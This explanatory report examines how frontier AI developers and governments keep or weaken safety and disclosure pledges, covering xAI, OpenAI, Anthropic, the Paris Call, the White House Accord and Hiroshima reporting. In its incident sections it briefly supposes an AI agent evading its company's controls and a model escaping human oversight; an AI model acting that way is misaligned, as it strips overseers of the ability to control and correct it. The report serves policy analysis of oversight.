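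In the passages SaferAI quotes from the framework, the sentence containing the limit refers to "system deployment" and makes no exception for coding. Elsewhere, xAI says it is "conceivable" that the benefits of a particular type of release could outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. xAI could have invoked that passage and explained the benefits. Its claim that the limit did not apply is much weaker, and this is the clearest of the four cases.

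xAI's 22-point miss is clear largely because the company had published a numerical threshold. No one could measure such a miss for a company whose threshold is "severe" risk. The precise thresholds that critics want therefore also make companies easier to embarrass, and other companies have probably noticed this.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Critics said that this classification required safeguards against misalignment. Gallagher writes that OpenAI refers to "activating associated safeguards" in the introduction to its safety report, but concedes on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

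OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

METR quotes the framework's general rule that a model at the High level must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before deployment. The rule has no exception for models with limited independence, which supports the critics. But it doesn't settle the dispute, because the "associated risk" of a skilled hacking model could cover the model's own misbehaviour or only misuse by people.

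OpenAI's interpretation may also be hard to apply, because the company says it has no robust way to measure whether a model can work independently for long periods. If the safeguards depend on that capability, OpenAI may not know when to apply them. No independent body could rule on the question before the release, and OpenAI's own interpretation prevailed.

### Promises weakened by revision

A company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions of seven companies' frameworks and recorded whether each commitment had become stronger or weaker. Zhu also checked whether the company's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or an announcement, would have alerted readers to the changes.

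Of 306 existing commitments that changed in substance, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, and counting them as changes lowers the share to a little under half. The count also weights all commitments equally, so dropping a promise to pause development counts the same as making a review less frequent.

The companies' accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the changes. The figure falls to 30% if companies are credited for mentioning the general subject without saying what had happened to the commitment. On the stricter count, the accounts did not clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

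Zhu's texts make it possible to compare the wording directly:

| Company and date of revision | Earlier promise | Later version | What the company said about the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pause scaling or delay deployment if it cannot meet its safety procedures | "Act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" | Nothing about this change |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Third-party testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | Nothing about this change |
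| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI progress, "e.g. 2x" | The same threshold without a number | It had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Do so at least every 12 months | It was "adjusting" the timetable to fit regulation |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause training if security is not ready | Delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead over competitors | A long public explanation |
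| Meta, April 2026 | Do not release a "high" risk model; use safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate | It stated the change plainly |

Readers have reason to treat the percentages with care because Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, Zhu was the only human coder, and Anthropic, which develops Claude, is one of the companies studied. The models often disagreed about whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. They agreed much more on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, so the finding that most altered commitments became weaker is more reliable than the exact share of changes that companies failed to announce.

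Some changes may weaken company policies less than they seem to. Meta's old rule already required the company to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, and the new one mainly clarifies that Meta can release the model once safeguards have done so. Google DeepMind's change is harder to defend because it removed the only number from a threshold, which makes the threshold less precise regardless of what the announcement said.

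Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its policy attracted the most attention because the company's promise to pause had been the strongest in the industry. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

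Karnofsky raises a serious concern. If a test result would force a company to stop while its rivals continue, the people running the test have a strong reason to pass the model. A weaker promise could therefore make testing more honest. But it also removes the consequence that made the test matter, and Anthropic alone decides whether it still has a significant lead.

Other companies have also tied their standards to what their rivals do. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision lets it consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. The Frontier Model Forum defends such clauses on the grounds that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But the clauses could also make one company's lower standard the baseline for the next. *From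 Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the same competitive pressure and notes that companies revise their commitments unilaterally.

Anthropic dropped a major promise in its 2026 revision but published its reasons, as the Seoul text requires. xAI did worse, because Zhu found no explanation for any of its four revisions. The last revision, in June 2026, replaced the MASK limit, which Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded, with general criteria that contain no number.

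## Pledges to share usage data, test results and incident reports

To judge whether a safety framework is working, outsiders need to know how people use a model, how it performs in tests and what has gone wrong. Companies and governments have made promises about all three since the Seoul summit. They have delivered most on usage data, which is the least embarrassing to publish, and least on incidents.

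### Usage data and the New Delhi commitments

On 19 February 2026 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at that year's summit. Companies voluntarily pledged to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, and to help improve the testing of AI in under-represented languages and cultures.

Accounts differ on who signed. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's review of the summit, lists eleven organisations: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, plus the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* omits Amazon and Cohere, but its list may not be complete.

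The usage pledge is meant to help governments understand how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to the Indian ministry's description in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed* (2026). Companies can share their statistics directly or through international collaborations (Kumar, *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, 2026). The Asia Group gives the deadline as the next summit, which will be held in Geneva in June 2027. None of these accounts mentions a minimum set of statistics, so a company could probably meet the pledge with a single chart of users by country.

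The Asia Group also expects companies to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework. But by the end of November 2026, Amazon had not filed a report under the current version of the framework's questionnaire, and Meta had never filed one under any version.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are the clearest examples of signatories that publish usage data. OpenAI launched a data service called Signals in the same month as the summit. In the launch report, OpenAI (2026) promised quarterly updates, public dashboards and data that anyone can download, but did not mention the New Delhi commitments.

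OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated on 26 October, draws on a sample of ChatGPT messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It shows which topics come up most, how use differs between age groups, and how countries rank by messages per person. OpenAI also sorts messages into "asking" for information, "doing" a task and "expressing" a view or feeling.

Several steps protect users' privacy. OpenAI first strips messages of identifying details, and software then sorts them into categories so that people don't have to read private conversations. The company leaves out users who give their age as under 18 and those who have opted out of having their data used for training. It publishes only figures that cover a large enough group. It also adds small, carefully calibrated random errors to the statistics, a technique called differential privacy, to prevent anyone from using the published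 tables to work out what one person did.

OpenAI acknowledges that the data covers only accounts that individuals manage, and leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding tool. The data therefore probably understates business and technical use, the kinds of use that matter most for a pledge about jobs and productivity. OpenAI publishes separate data on organisations under the name Enterprise Signals.

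Anthropic began its Economic Index in February 2025, a year before the summit. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) noted that only AI providers can directly see what people do with their tools. The index, last updated on 26 June 2026, covers every US state and hundreds of occupations, and distinguishes between people who collaborate with the company's model, Claude, and people who delegate work to it.

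Microsoft also started before the pledge. Its *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) used data from more than 100 countries and reported that over 1.2 billion people had used AI tools in less than three years. The next edition, *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), also looked at employment. The number of software developers in the United States rose by 8.5% in 2025 to a record of about 2.2 million, even as AI took on more coding. Microsoft suggests that organisations may respond to cheaper software by building more of it, but says it is too early to know the full effect on jobs.

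The pledge therefore does not explain Anthropic's or Microsoft's publications. OpenAI describes Signals as an extension of its earlier research, though the summit may have influenced the timing of the launch. The pledge will matter more if it leads companies such as Amazon and Meta to publish comparable data, or makes it awkward for companies that already publish to stop.

For now, usage figures from different companies are hard to combine. Suppose a lawyer drafts a contract with a chatbot. OpenAI would count most of the lawyer's messages to ChatGPT as "doing", because the lawyer wants a piece of text. Anthropic would classify the same work in Claude by whether the lawyer worked on the draft with Claude or handed it over. Both approaches are reasonable, but a labour ministry could not add up the results to find out how much legal work people give to AI.

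Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Microsoft estimates how many of a country's people use AI, while OpenAI counts messages per person. A country with a few very heavy users could rank high on OpenAI's list and low on Microsoft's.

Companies also decide which questions to answer. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) concedes that the analyses AI developers publish often answer the developers' own questions rather than those of outside researchers. Public collections of conversations are the main alternative, but they overrepresent casual use. In a pilot that year, three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude, Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed the results independently. This gives researchers much more than a dashboard would, although Anthropic still controls the data and decides who can study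 it.

Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports mixed reactions to the commitments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought having any commitments at all was a good sign, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, complained that subjects from child safety to loss of control were widely discussed in the corridors but "didn't make it to the official outcome".

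Usage data of this kind can't make up for that omission. Suppose the imaginary developer Larch has ten million users, and 40 of them try to get help with a pathogen. Those 40 are 0.0004% of its users and would go unnoticed in a broad category such as "seeking information". If Larch gave them a separate category, the group would be too small to publish under rules like OpenAI's. Aggregation protects ordinary users but also hides rare and dangerous ones, so governments need other information to learn about misuse.

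### Joint tests by government institutes

The second New Delhi pledge is about testing. According to Global Government Forum, organisations and governments will work together on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages, with "flexibility" in their choice of tools and methods. The Indian ministry's description includes no promise to publish test scores. Around the time of the summit, Anthropic was working on locally relevant evaluations with the Indian organisations Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, according to The Asia Group.

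At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The resulting network first met in San Francisco that November, with members from nine countries and the EU.

The institutes need to cooperate because two careful testers can get very different scores from the same model. Suppose Larch's model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will record a success rate of about 30%, while one that allows five independent attempts and counts any success will record about 83%, because the chance of failing all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Question wording, the tools a model may use and the grading method can also change the result. If governments don't agree on such details, sharing scores may confuse them more than it helps.

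American, British and Singaporean testers ran the first joint exercise in 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta. They tested its general academic knowledge, its tendency to make up answers and its performance in several languages. In the next exercise, testers translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The testers also found that when AI systems graded the answers, people still had to check the grades.

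The third exercise, in 2025, tested whether AI agents might leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. The testers focused more on problems with the testing methods than on how well the models did.

These exercises have produced useful public evidence about how to test models, but companies have disclosed little new information as a result. Anyone can download the models used in the first two exercises, so the institutes could test them without asking the developers for access. Tests of unreleased models depend on separate agreements between a company and an institute. The network itself cannot demand access.

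In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris Call, as published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses the new name, which describes the group's joint exercises well.

### How little the Paris and Évian summits added

The leaders' statement from the February 2025 Paris summit added almost nothing on disclosure. Its supporters noted the voluntary commitments from earlier summits and said they would keep working on AI transparency, but did not ask companies for any new information. The summit mattered for disclosure mainly because it was the deadline for companies to publish the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

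In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) quotes G7 leaders at the June 2026 Évian summit as agreeing to the "sharing of data, impartial evaluations and common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models. Bitter writes for the G7 Research Group, which tracks the summits from the University of Toronto. The quoted passage does not specify who would carry out the evaluations, who would see the results or when any of this would happen.

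The leaders also wanted the G7's cyber expert group to improve information sharing "as appropriate". iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* adds that they asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. This work could lead governments to ask companies for more information, but it does not commit companies to provide any.

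Access to models was the more urgent subject at Évian. On 12 June, days before the summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice, according to Bitter. iTnews describes the order more narrowly, as an instruction to block foreign nationals. Leaders then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies use advanced American models. A government with access could run useful tests of its own, but access alone would not give it the developer's test results.

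Bitter's overall verdict is favourable. Digital matters accounted for a smaller share of the commitments than at the 2025 summit, but Bitter thinks their substance more than made up for this, largely because the leaders tried to cooperate on AI while reducing their dependence on the United States. However, Évian produced little on disclosure that can be checked.

### Who signed the Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France returned to the subject five months later, at a meeting in Paris on 9 November 2026 that many participants joined by video. Governments and companies there agreed on the Paris Call for AI safety and security. About 50 people took part, according to Stanciuc, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic.

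The official lists of signatories do not match. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Hugging Face, Domyn and Black Forest Labs. The list includes four civil society organisations, among them SaferAI and LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio leads. Press reports gave the same numbers of states and companies.

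The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a later list on 10 November. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the number of states to nine. But it omits Sakana AI, which leaves nine companies, and includes no civil society organisations.

According to the Canadian page, the declaration is open to new endorsements and the page is still being updated, which helps to explain the extra states. This does not explain why Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is missing from a list that adds Japan. The company may have withdrawn, or an official may have made a mistake. The Dutch list is newer, so it is the better guide to the states, but the number of companies is either nine or ten. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta.

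The text also varies slightly between versions. In those from the Élysée and the Dutch ministry, the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version omits "verification" from this list, but this has little practical effect because the word appears in the introduction.

### What the signatories promised on test results

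In the Paris Call's most concrete promise, the signatories "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format, so that readers can compare them. They also agree to create a shared public repository, which "could" include protocols for attacking a model to find its weaknesses, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results.

If the signatories carry this out, it would be easier for researchers to compare models. They now have to search separate system cards, which may describe different tests with different rules. A common format could require each developer to state how many attempts a model had, which tools it could use and whether its safeguards were on. With those details, the 30% and 83% scores for Larch's model would no longer appear to conflict.

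However, the signatories did not choose a format, a host for the repository or a date, and they left "non-sensitive" undefined. Under the Seoul commitments, a company that withholds commercial information should weigh the harm of disclosure against the benefit to society. The Paris Call has no such test. If Larch's model beats specialists on a virology test by 15 percentage points, Larch could classify the score as sensitive on safety grounds because it would attract thieves. It could also do so because the score would reveal the model's strength to competitors or alarm customers, reasons that have little to do with safety.

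The signatories also do not make clear whose evaluations they mean. Both governments and companies signed, so the natural reading covers companies' internal tests as well as those of public institutes. A narrower reading would cover only joint evaluations under the new framework, which does not yet exist.

The verbs differ in strength across the document. Based on the Dutch ministry's version, the main provisions that bear on disclosure are these:

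| Who | Verb | Action | Limits and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signatories | "agree" | Publish evaluation findings and create a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings; no date or host |
| All signatories | "commit" | Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Depends on what standards exist |
| Developers | "commit" | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | No audience or date |
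| Developers | "commit" | Support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | "Where appropriate", "proportionate to the risk", "as appropriate" and consistent with existing practices |
| Developers | "recognize" | The importance of continuous risk management and reporting lines that protect internal researchers | No promise to publish anything |
| All signatories | "recognize" | The value of aligning how they classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones | No duty to report |
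| All signatories | "recognize" | The value of "exploring whether" a cooperation mechanism on incidents would help | No promise to create one |
| Policy makers | "commit" | Offer confidential channels to whistleblowers | Covers concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |

The developers' promise to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks has no exception, because the phrase "where appropriate" comes after it and applies to independent evaluation. Read literally, the promise would require Larch to disclose that its unfiltered model can help with a step in making a pathogen. But it doesn't specify who must be told, so Larch could tell only the Canadian government, or a few customers under a confidentiality agreement, and still argue that it had disclosed the risk.

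The promise on independent evaluation is much weaker. Companies support such evaluation where it is appropriate and proportionate, and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The reference to existing practices matters most, because it means that probably no company would have to change its behaviour. A developer could continue to give outside testers two weeks with each model, or give them no access and say that this is its existing practice.

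By contrast, the signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities. This promise adds little, though it sounds like the toughest in the document, because companies are already supposed to comply with mandatory standards, and where an authority has neither set nor recognised any standards, there is nothing to comply with. It could matter more if a government formally recognises a voluntary standard and then expects the signatories to follow it.

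The testing network has only a supporting role. The signatories "recognize" that it and similar bodies can help make methods and results comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions. They do not ask it to design the common format or run the repository, although its joint exercises make it an obvious candidate for that work.

### Incidents

Before companies and governments can share incident reports, they need to agree on what an incident is. In 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be an injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses the term "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

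In February 2025 the OECD followed with a common reporting framework for AI incidents. Its 29 criteria cover details such as the type of harm, its severity, who was harmed and which system was involved. This framework is separate from the similarly named Hiroshima reporting framework, which covers an organisation's general practices rather than single events.

A common format would help governments see patterns. If officials in Canada and France each record a fraud committed with Larch's model and use the same fields, they can see that both cases involve the same weakness. But the OECD cannot make companies fill in the form it offers governments. Countries can also adapt the form to their own laws and policies, which makes it easier to adopt but may make the reports harder to compare.

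The OECD also runs its own public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. It relies on news reports, so it works best for harms that journalists can see, such as a deepfake or a car crash. If an AI agent inside a company evades its controls and staff quietly stop it, no newspaper is likely to find out. The monitor is most likely to omit such near misses, which are probably the most useful warnings for other developers.

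In the Paris Call, governments, researchers and companies declare themselves "committed" to sharing information, reporting incidents and giving early warnings, and they describe rapid alert systems as "essential". The wording is weaker on the details, where the signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements so that they classify incidents in the same way and share timely information. The signatories do not undertake to use the OECD's framework or any other. Unlike some laws, the Paris Call sets no deadlines for incident reports.

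The signatories are even more cautious about creating a new cooperation mechanism. They recognise only the value of exploring whether one would help and what it might cover, so a signatory could discuss the idea at one meeting, reject it and still meet the commitment.

The passage is stronger in its scope than in its verbs. It covers "serious cyber and AI control incidents", which would include a successful hack using an AI system or a model that evades human oversight. It also covers "other material precursor signals of serious harm", so it is not limited to cases in which someone has already been hurt. Information could pass between companies and governments, between governments, or between companies. The reference to sharing between companies is an advance on the Seoul commitments, in which companies agreed to share certain details with trusted actors but did not mention competitors.

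Suppose one of Larch's testers bypasses the filter on its biological knowledge. Nobody has been harmed, so under the OECD's definitions this is at most a hazard. It is neither a cyber incident nor a loss of control, so under the Paris Call it would have to count as a precursor signal. Larch would decide whether the signal was "material". If Larch did not report it, it would have ignored a practice whose value it recognised, but it would not have broken a promise.

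Policy makers make a firmer commitment to whistleblowers, promising secure and confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds and without fear of retaliation. Canada signed, so an engineer who knew that Larch had kept quiet about a serious flaw should eventually have somewhere to report it. These channels could bring out incidents that companies would rather not share. The commitment is also easy to check by seeing whether a government has set up such a channel.

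### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

Stanciuc reported the day after the signing that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, had criticised the Paris Call as too weak. Stanciuc also noted that the signatories did not agree on any shared limits to risk. CeSIA has long been concerned with such limits, and in 2025 it helped organise an international appeal for governments to set "red lines" that AI must not cross.

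The text supports this criticism. It has no penalty for breaking a commitment, no body to check compliance, and hardly any promises with a date or number that would make a breach obvious. A company could be dangerously careless by CeSIA's standards and still comply with most of the document.

Macron presented the result as more demanding than it is. In a post that Stanciuc reproduces, he said that everyone had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and greater responsibility for developers. But the promise on independent evaluation applies only "where appropriate", and signatories say only that they value the sharing of alerts.

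The declaration's signatories argue that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks of frontier models alone, because the models cross borders. They present the declaration as a starting point that builds on the Hiroshima Process and the Seoul commitments. They expect independent evaluation to create the trust people need before adopting AI more widely, and clear liability rules to give companies legal certainty. On this view, a loose agreement is a reasonable first step towards common standards, because governments and companies must agree on how to test models before they can agree on what results are acceptable.

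Some demanding critics of the industry evidently found this persuasive enough to sign. The Canadian list includes Bengio's LawZero and SaferAI, whose researchers gave the companies' safety frameworks a median score of 18%. They may have reasoned that they could quote a public promise to disclose known risks when a company stays silent.

The gentle wording attracted OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, the United States or China. This weakens the argument for starting gently, because the absent developers and governments are among those that matter most. Some of the companies that signed have also yet to fulfil earlier promises. Mistral AI, for example, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but had still not published a safety framework when researchers checked in September 2026.

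The public repository is the best early test of the signatories' case. They can build it without a new law or an agreed limit on risk, and several already publish results they could add. If they have not chosen a host and a format by the Geneva summit in June 2027, it will be hard to attribute the delay to technical difficulty.

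## Who takes part, and why companies disclose without a legal duty

OpenAI and Anthropic have joined all the main voluntary schemes, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek has joined none of the international ones. Most other leading developers have joined only some. No law required any of them to join, so their choices offer clues to what companies think they gain from disclosure.

### Which developers have joined which schemes

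The table below covers the Hiroshima reports, the Seoul commitments, the Paris Call and the White House Accord. The Accord is a set of voluntary safety promises that six American companies signed with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. The Hiroshima column follows the OECD's list at the end of November 2026. The Seoul column also shows which companies have published the safety framework they promised, according to METR.

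| Developer | Hiroshima report | Seoul commitments | Paris Call | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 and 2026 | Yes, with framework | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | 2025 and 2026 | Yes, with framework | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 2025 and 2026 | Yes, with framework | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | 2025 and 2026 | Yes, with framework | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 2026 | Yes, with framework | Yes | No |
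| Amazon | 2025 | Yes, with framework | No | No |
| Meta | None | Yes, with framework | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | None | Yes, with framework | No | Yes |
| xAI | None | Yes, with framework | No | Yes, as part of SpaceX |
| Mistral AI | None | Yes, no framework | Yes | No |
| Zhipu | None | Yes, no framework | No | No |
| DeepSeek | None | No | No | No |

Eleven of these twelve developers signed the Seoul commitments, and nine of the eleven published a framework. Only six have ever filed a Hiroshima report, although the questionnaire is less demanding. A company can complete it without naming a level of risk at which it would stop. Publicity probably explains part of the difference. The Seoul signatories had a public deadline, whereas the Hiroshima questionnaire is open to a much wider range of organisations, so one missing company attracts less notice.

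A company with a gap in the table may have been ineligible to report rather than unwilling. Bogen and colleagues count 13 countries whose governments backed the Hiroshima Process through its Friends Group but whose companies were not eligible to use version 1 of the questionnaire, although the position of three EU members on the list was unclear. One of the 13 was the United Arab Emirates, home of two Seoul signatories, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the Global Partnership, so DeepSeek and Zhipu probably could not have reported in 2025 either.

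Meta and Mistral AI had not reported by late 2025, although both belonged to the task force that helped design the questionnaire. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of its 17 members had reported by then. The task force listed Google and Google DeepMind separately. If Google's report covers both, the nine members that had not reported were Databricks, iGenius, Leonardo, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenText, SaferAI, the German research centre DFKI and the French testing laboratory LNE.

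That count slightly overstates the reluctance. SaferAI and LNE mainly assess other organisations' work, so many of the questions hardly apply to them. OpenText has since reported, bringing the total to nine of the 17. It is still odd for a large developer to help write a questionnaire and not answer it.

### China's domestic commitments

In December 2024, DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese companies to sign a set of AI Safety Commitments under the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body. METR refers readers to a Carnegie Endowment article on how closely these mirror the Seoul commitments.

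The similarity suggests that Chinese and Western developers broadly agree on what a responsible company should promise. But the promises are hard to check from outside China, because none of the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments has published a framework and no Chinese developer appears on the OECD's list. The gap extends beyond China. A German hospital choosing between DeepSeek and Mistral AI would find neither a Hiroshima report nor a Seoul framework from either company.

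### The White House Accord

The United States did not sign the Paris Call and has made its own arrangements with developers. In August 2026 officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House and settled on a voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government did not publish the rules, which annoyed smaller developers.

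The Accord followed in September, and this time Trump posted the text online. Its main author was Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, which executives agreed to over lunch at the White House. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

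The Accord was one page long, with no penalties or timetable. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, list its main promises: each company would set up "robust internal controls", have an independent outside auditor assess whether they work, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

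On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company should form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January, a weaker promise than the others.

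These dates make the Accord easier to check than the Paris Call, which has none, but most of the promises concern what happens inside a company. The roadmap is the only item on the December list that companies must announce. The auditors report to the board and have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December, receive a damning report in June and keep it private without breaking any of the dated promises. Rugaber and colleagues note that the signatories had already taken or promised some of these steps.

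### What reporting companies hope to gain

Three Japanese academics, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations that filed a Hiroshima report and asked why their companies report. They published the results in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, a University of Tokyo working paper. Seven of the companies were Japanese, and the other four were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The online interviews, held in April and May 2025, lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company. Most interviewees had drafted their company's answers. They spoke for themselves rather than for their employers, and the researchers promised them anonymity.

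The companies wrote for five audiences. Some wrote for international bodies such as the OECD, to show that they follow emerging global norms. Others wrote for ministries, regulators and legislators, hoping to win their trust and influence future rules. Companies that sell to other businesses wrote more technical reports to help clients and partners judge them as suppliers. Some addressed the general public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs, and explained abstract ideas with familiar examples. The fifth audience was the companies' own staff, because preparing the answers made departments agree on who was responsible for what.

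Only some of these readers, such as clients comparing suppliers, need to tell a good report from a weak one. A company can show the G7 that it supports the process by filing almost any report, and its staff can benefit from preparing one even if the published text is vague. These motives may help explain why so many reports stay general.

The effort also varied, as some companies mostly rearranged information they had already published, while others had to collect theirs from scratch. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to the departments involved. Interviewees complained that few people inside or outside their companies understood why the framework mattered. One interviewee thought interest from shareholders and large investors could be a strong incentive.

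Everyone in the study worked for a company that had reported, so the interviews cannot explain why Meta did not report. Anthropic and seven smaller organisations did not take part in the study, in some cases because they never replied. The large share of Japanese companies may also matter, since Japan's government launched the Hiroshima Process, which gave those companies a particular reason to support it.

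### When silence looks like bad news

Economists have a more general explanation for voluntary disclosure. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that buyers have reason to distrust a seller who keeps quiet, because a seller with a good product would want to prove it. Sellers therefore disclose to avoid that distrust.

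Suppose four hypothetical developers sell similar models with true safety scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80. Customers pay more for safer models. A firm can prove its score or stay silent, but it cannot lie. Customers know which scores exist but cannot tell the silent firms apart, so they value each silent firm at the group's average score.

| Firms still silent | Customers value each at | Best silent firm | Its gain from disclosing, no cost | Its gain if disclosing costs 15 |
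|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 80 | 30 | 15 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 | 10 | −5 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | −15 |

If nobody discloses, customers value every firm at 50, so the firm at 80 can gain 30 by proving its score. The remaining firms then average 40, so the firm at 60 also gains by disclosing. That lowers the average to 30, and the firm at 40 discloses too. The firm at 20 gains nothing from disclosing, but customers can work out its score anyway.

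Suppose disclosure now costs 15, because lawyers must check the text and rivals may learn something from it. The firm at 80 still discloses, since it keeps 65 by disclosing and would get 50 by staying silent. The firm at 60 would not go first, because it would keep only 45. But once the firm at 80 has disclosed, silence is worth only 40, so the firm at 60 discloses too. The firm at 40 stays silent, because it would keep 25 by disclosing and gets 30 by staying silent alongside the firm at 20. Customers then value both silent firms at 30, which overrates the firm at 20 and underrates the firm at 40.

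If the cost fell below 10, the firm at 40 would disclose too. A simpler questionnaire could therefore bring in more companies, as the OECD hoped when it wrote version 2.0. This should work best for small firms, because staff time is a large part of their cost. A frontier developer probably worries more about trade secrets and lawsuits, and a shorter form would do little to reduce those risks.

The argument fails if customers cannot check what firms claim. All four firms can then claim a score of 80. Customers know this, so they ignore the claims and value every firm at 50, as if nobody had reported. Hiroshima reports are closer to this case than to the one in the table, because most of the answers are too general to verify and the OECD does not assess them.

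In this version of the model, no firm would spend anything on reporting. Dozens of organisations did, which suggests that they wanted something else, such as governments' goodwill or the internal benefits that the Tokyo interviewees described.

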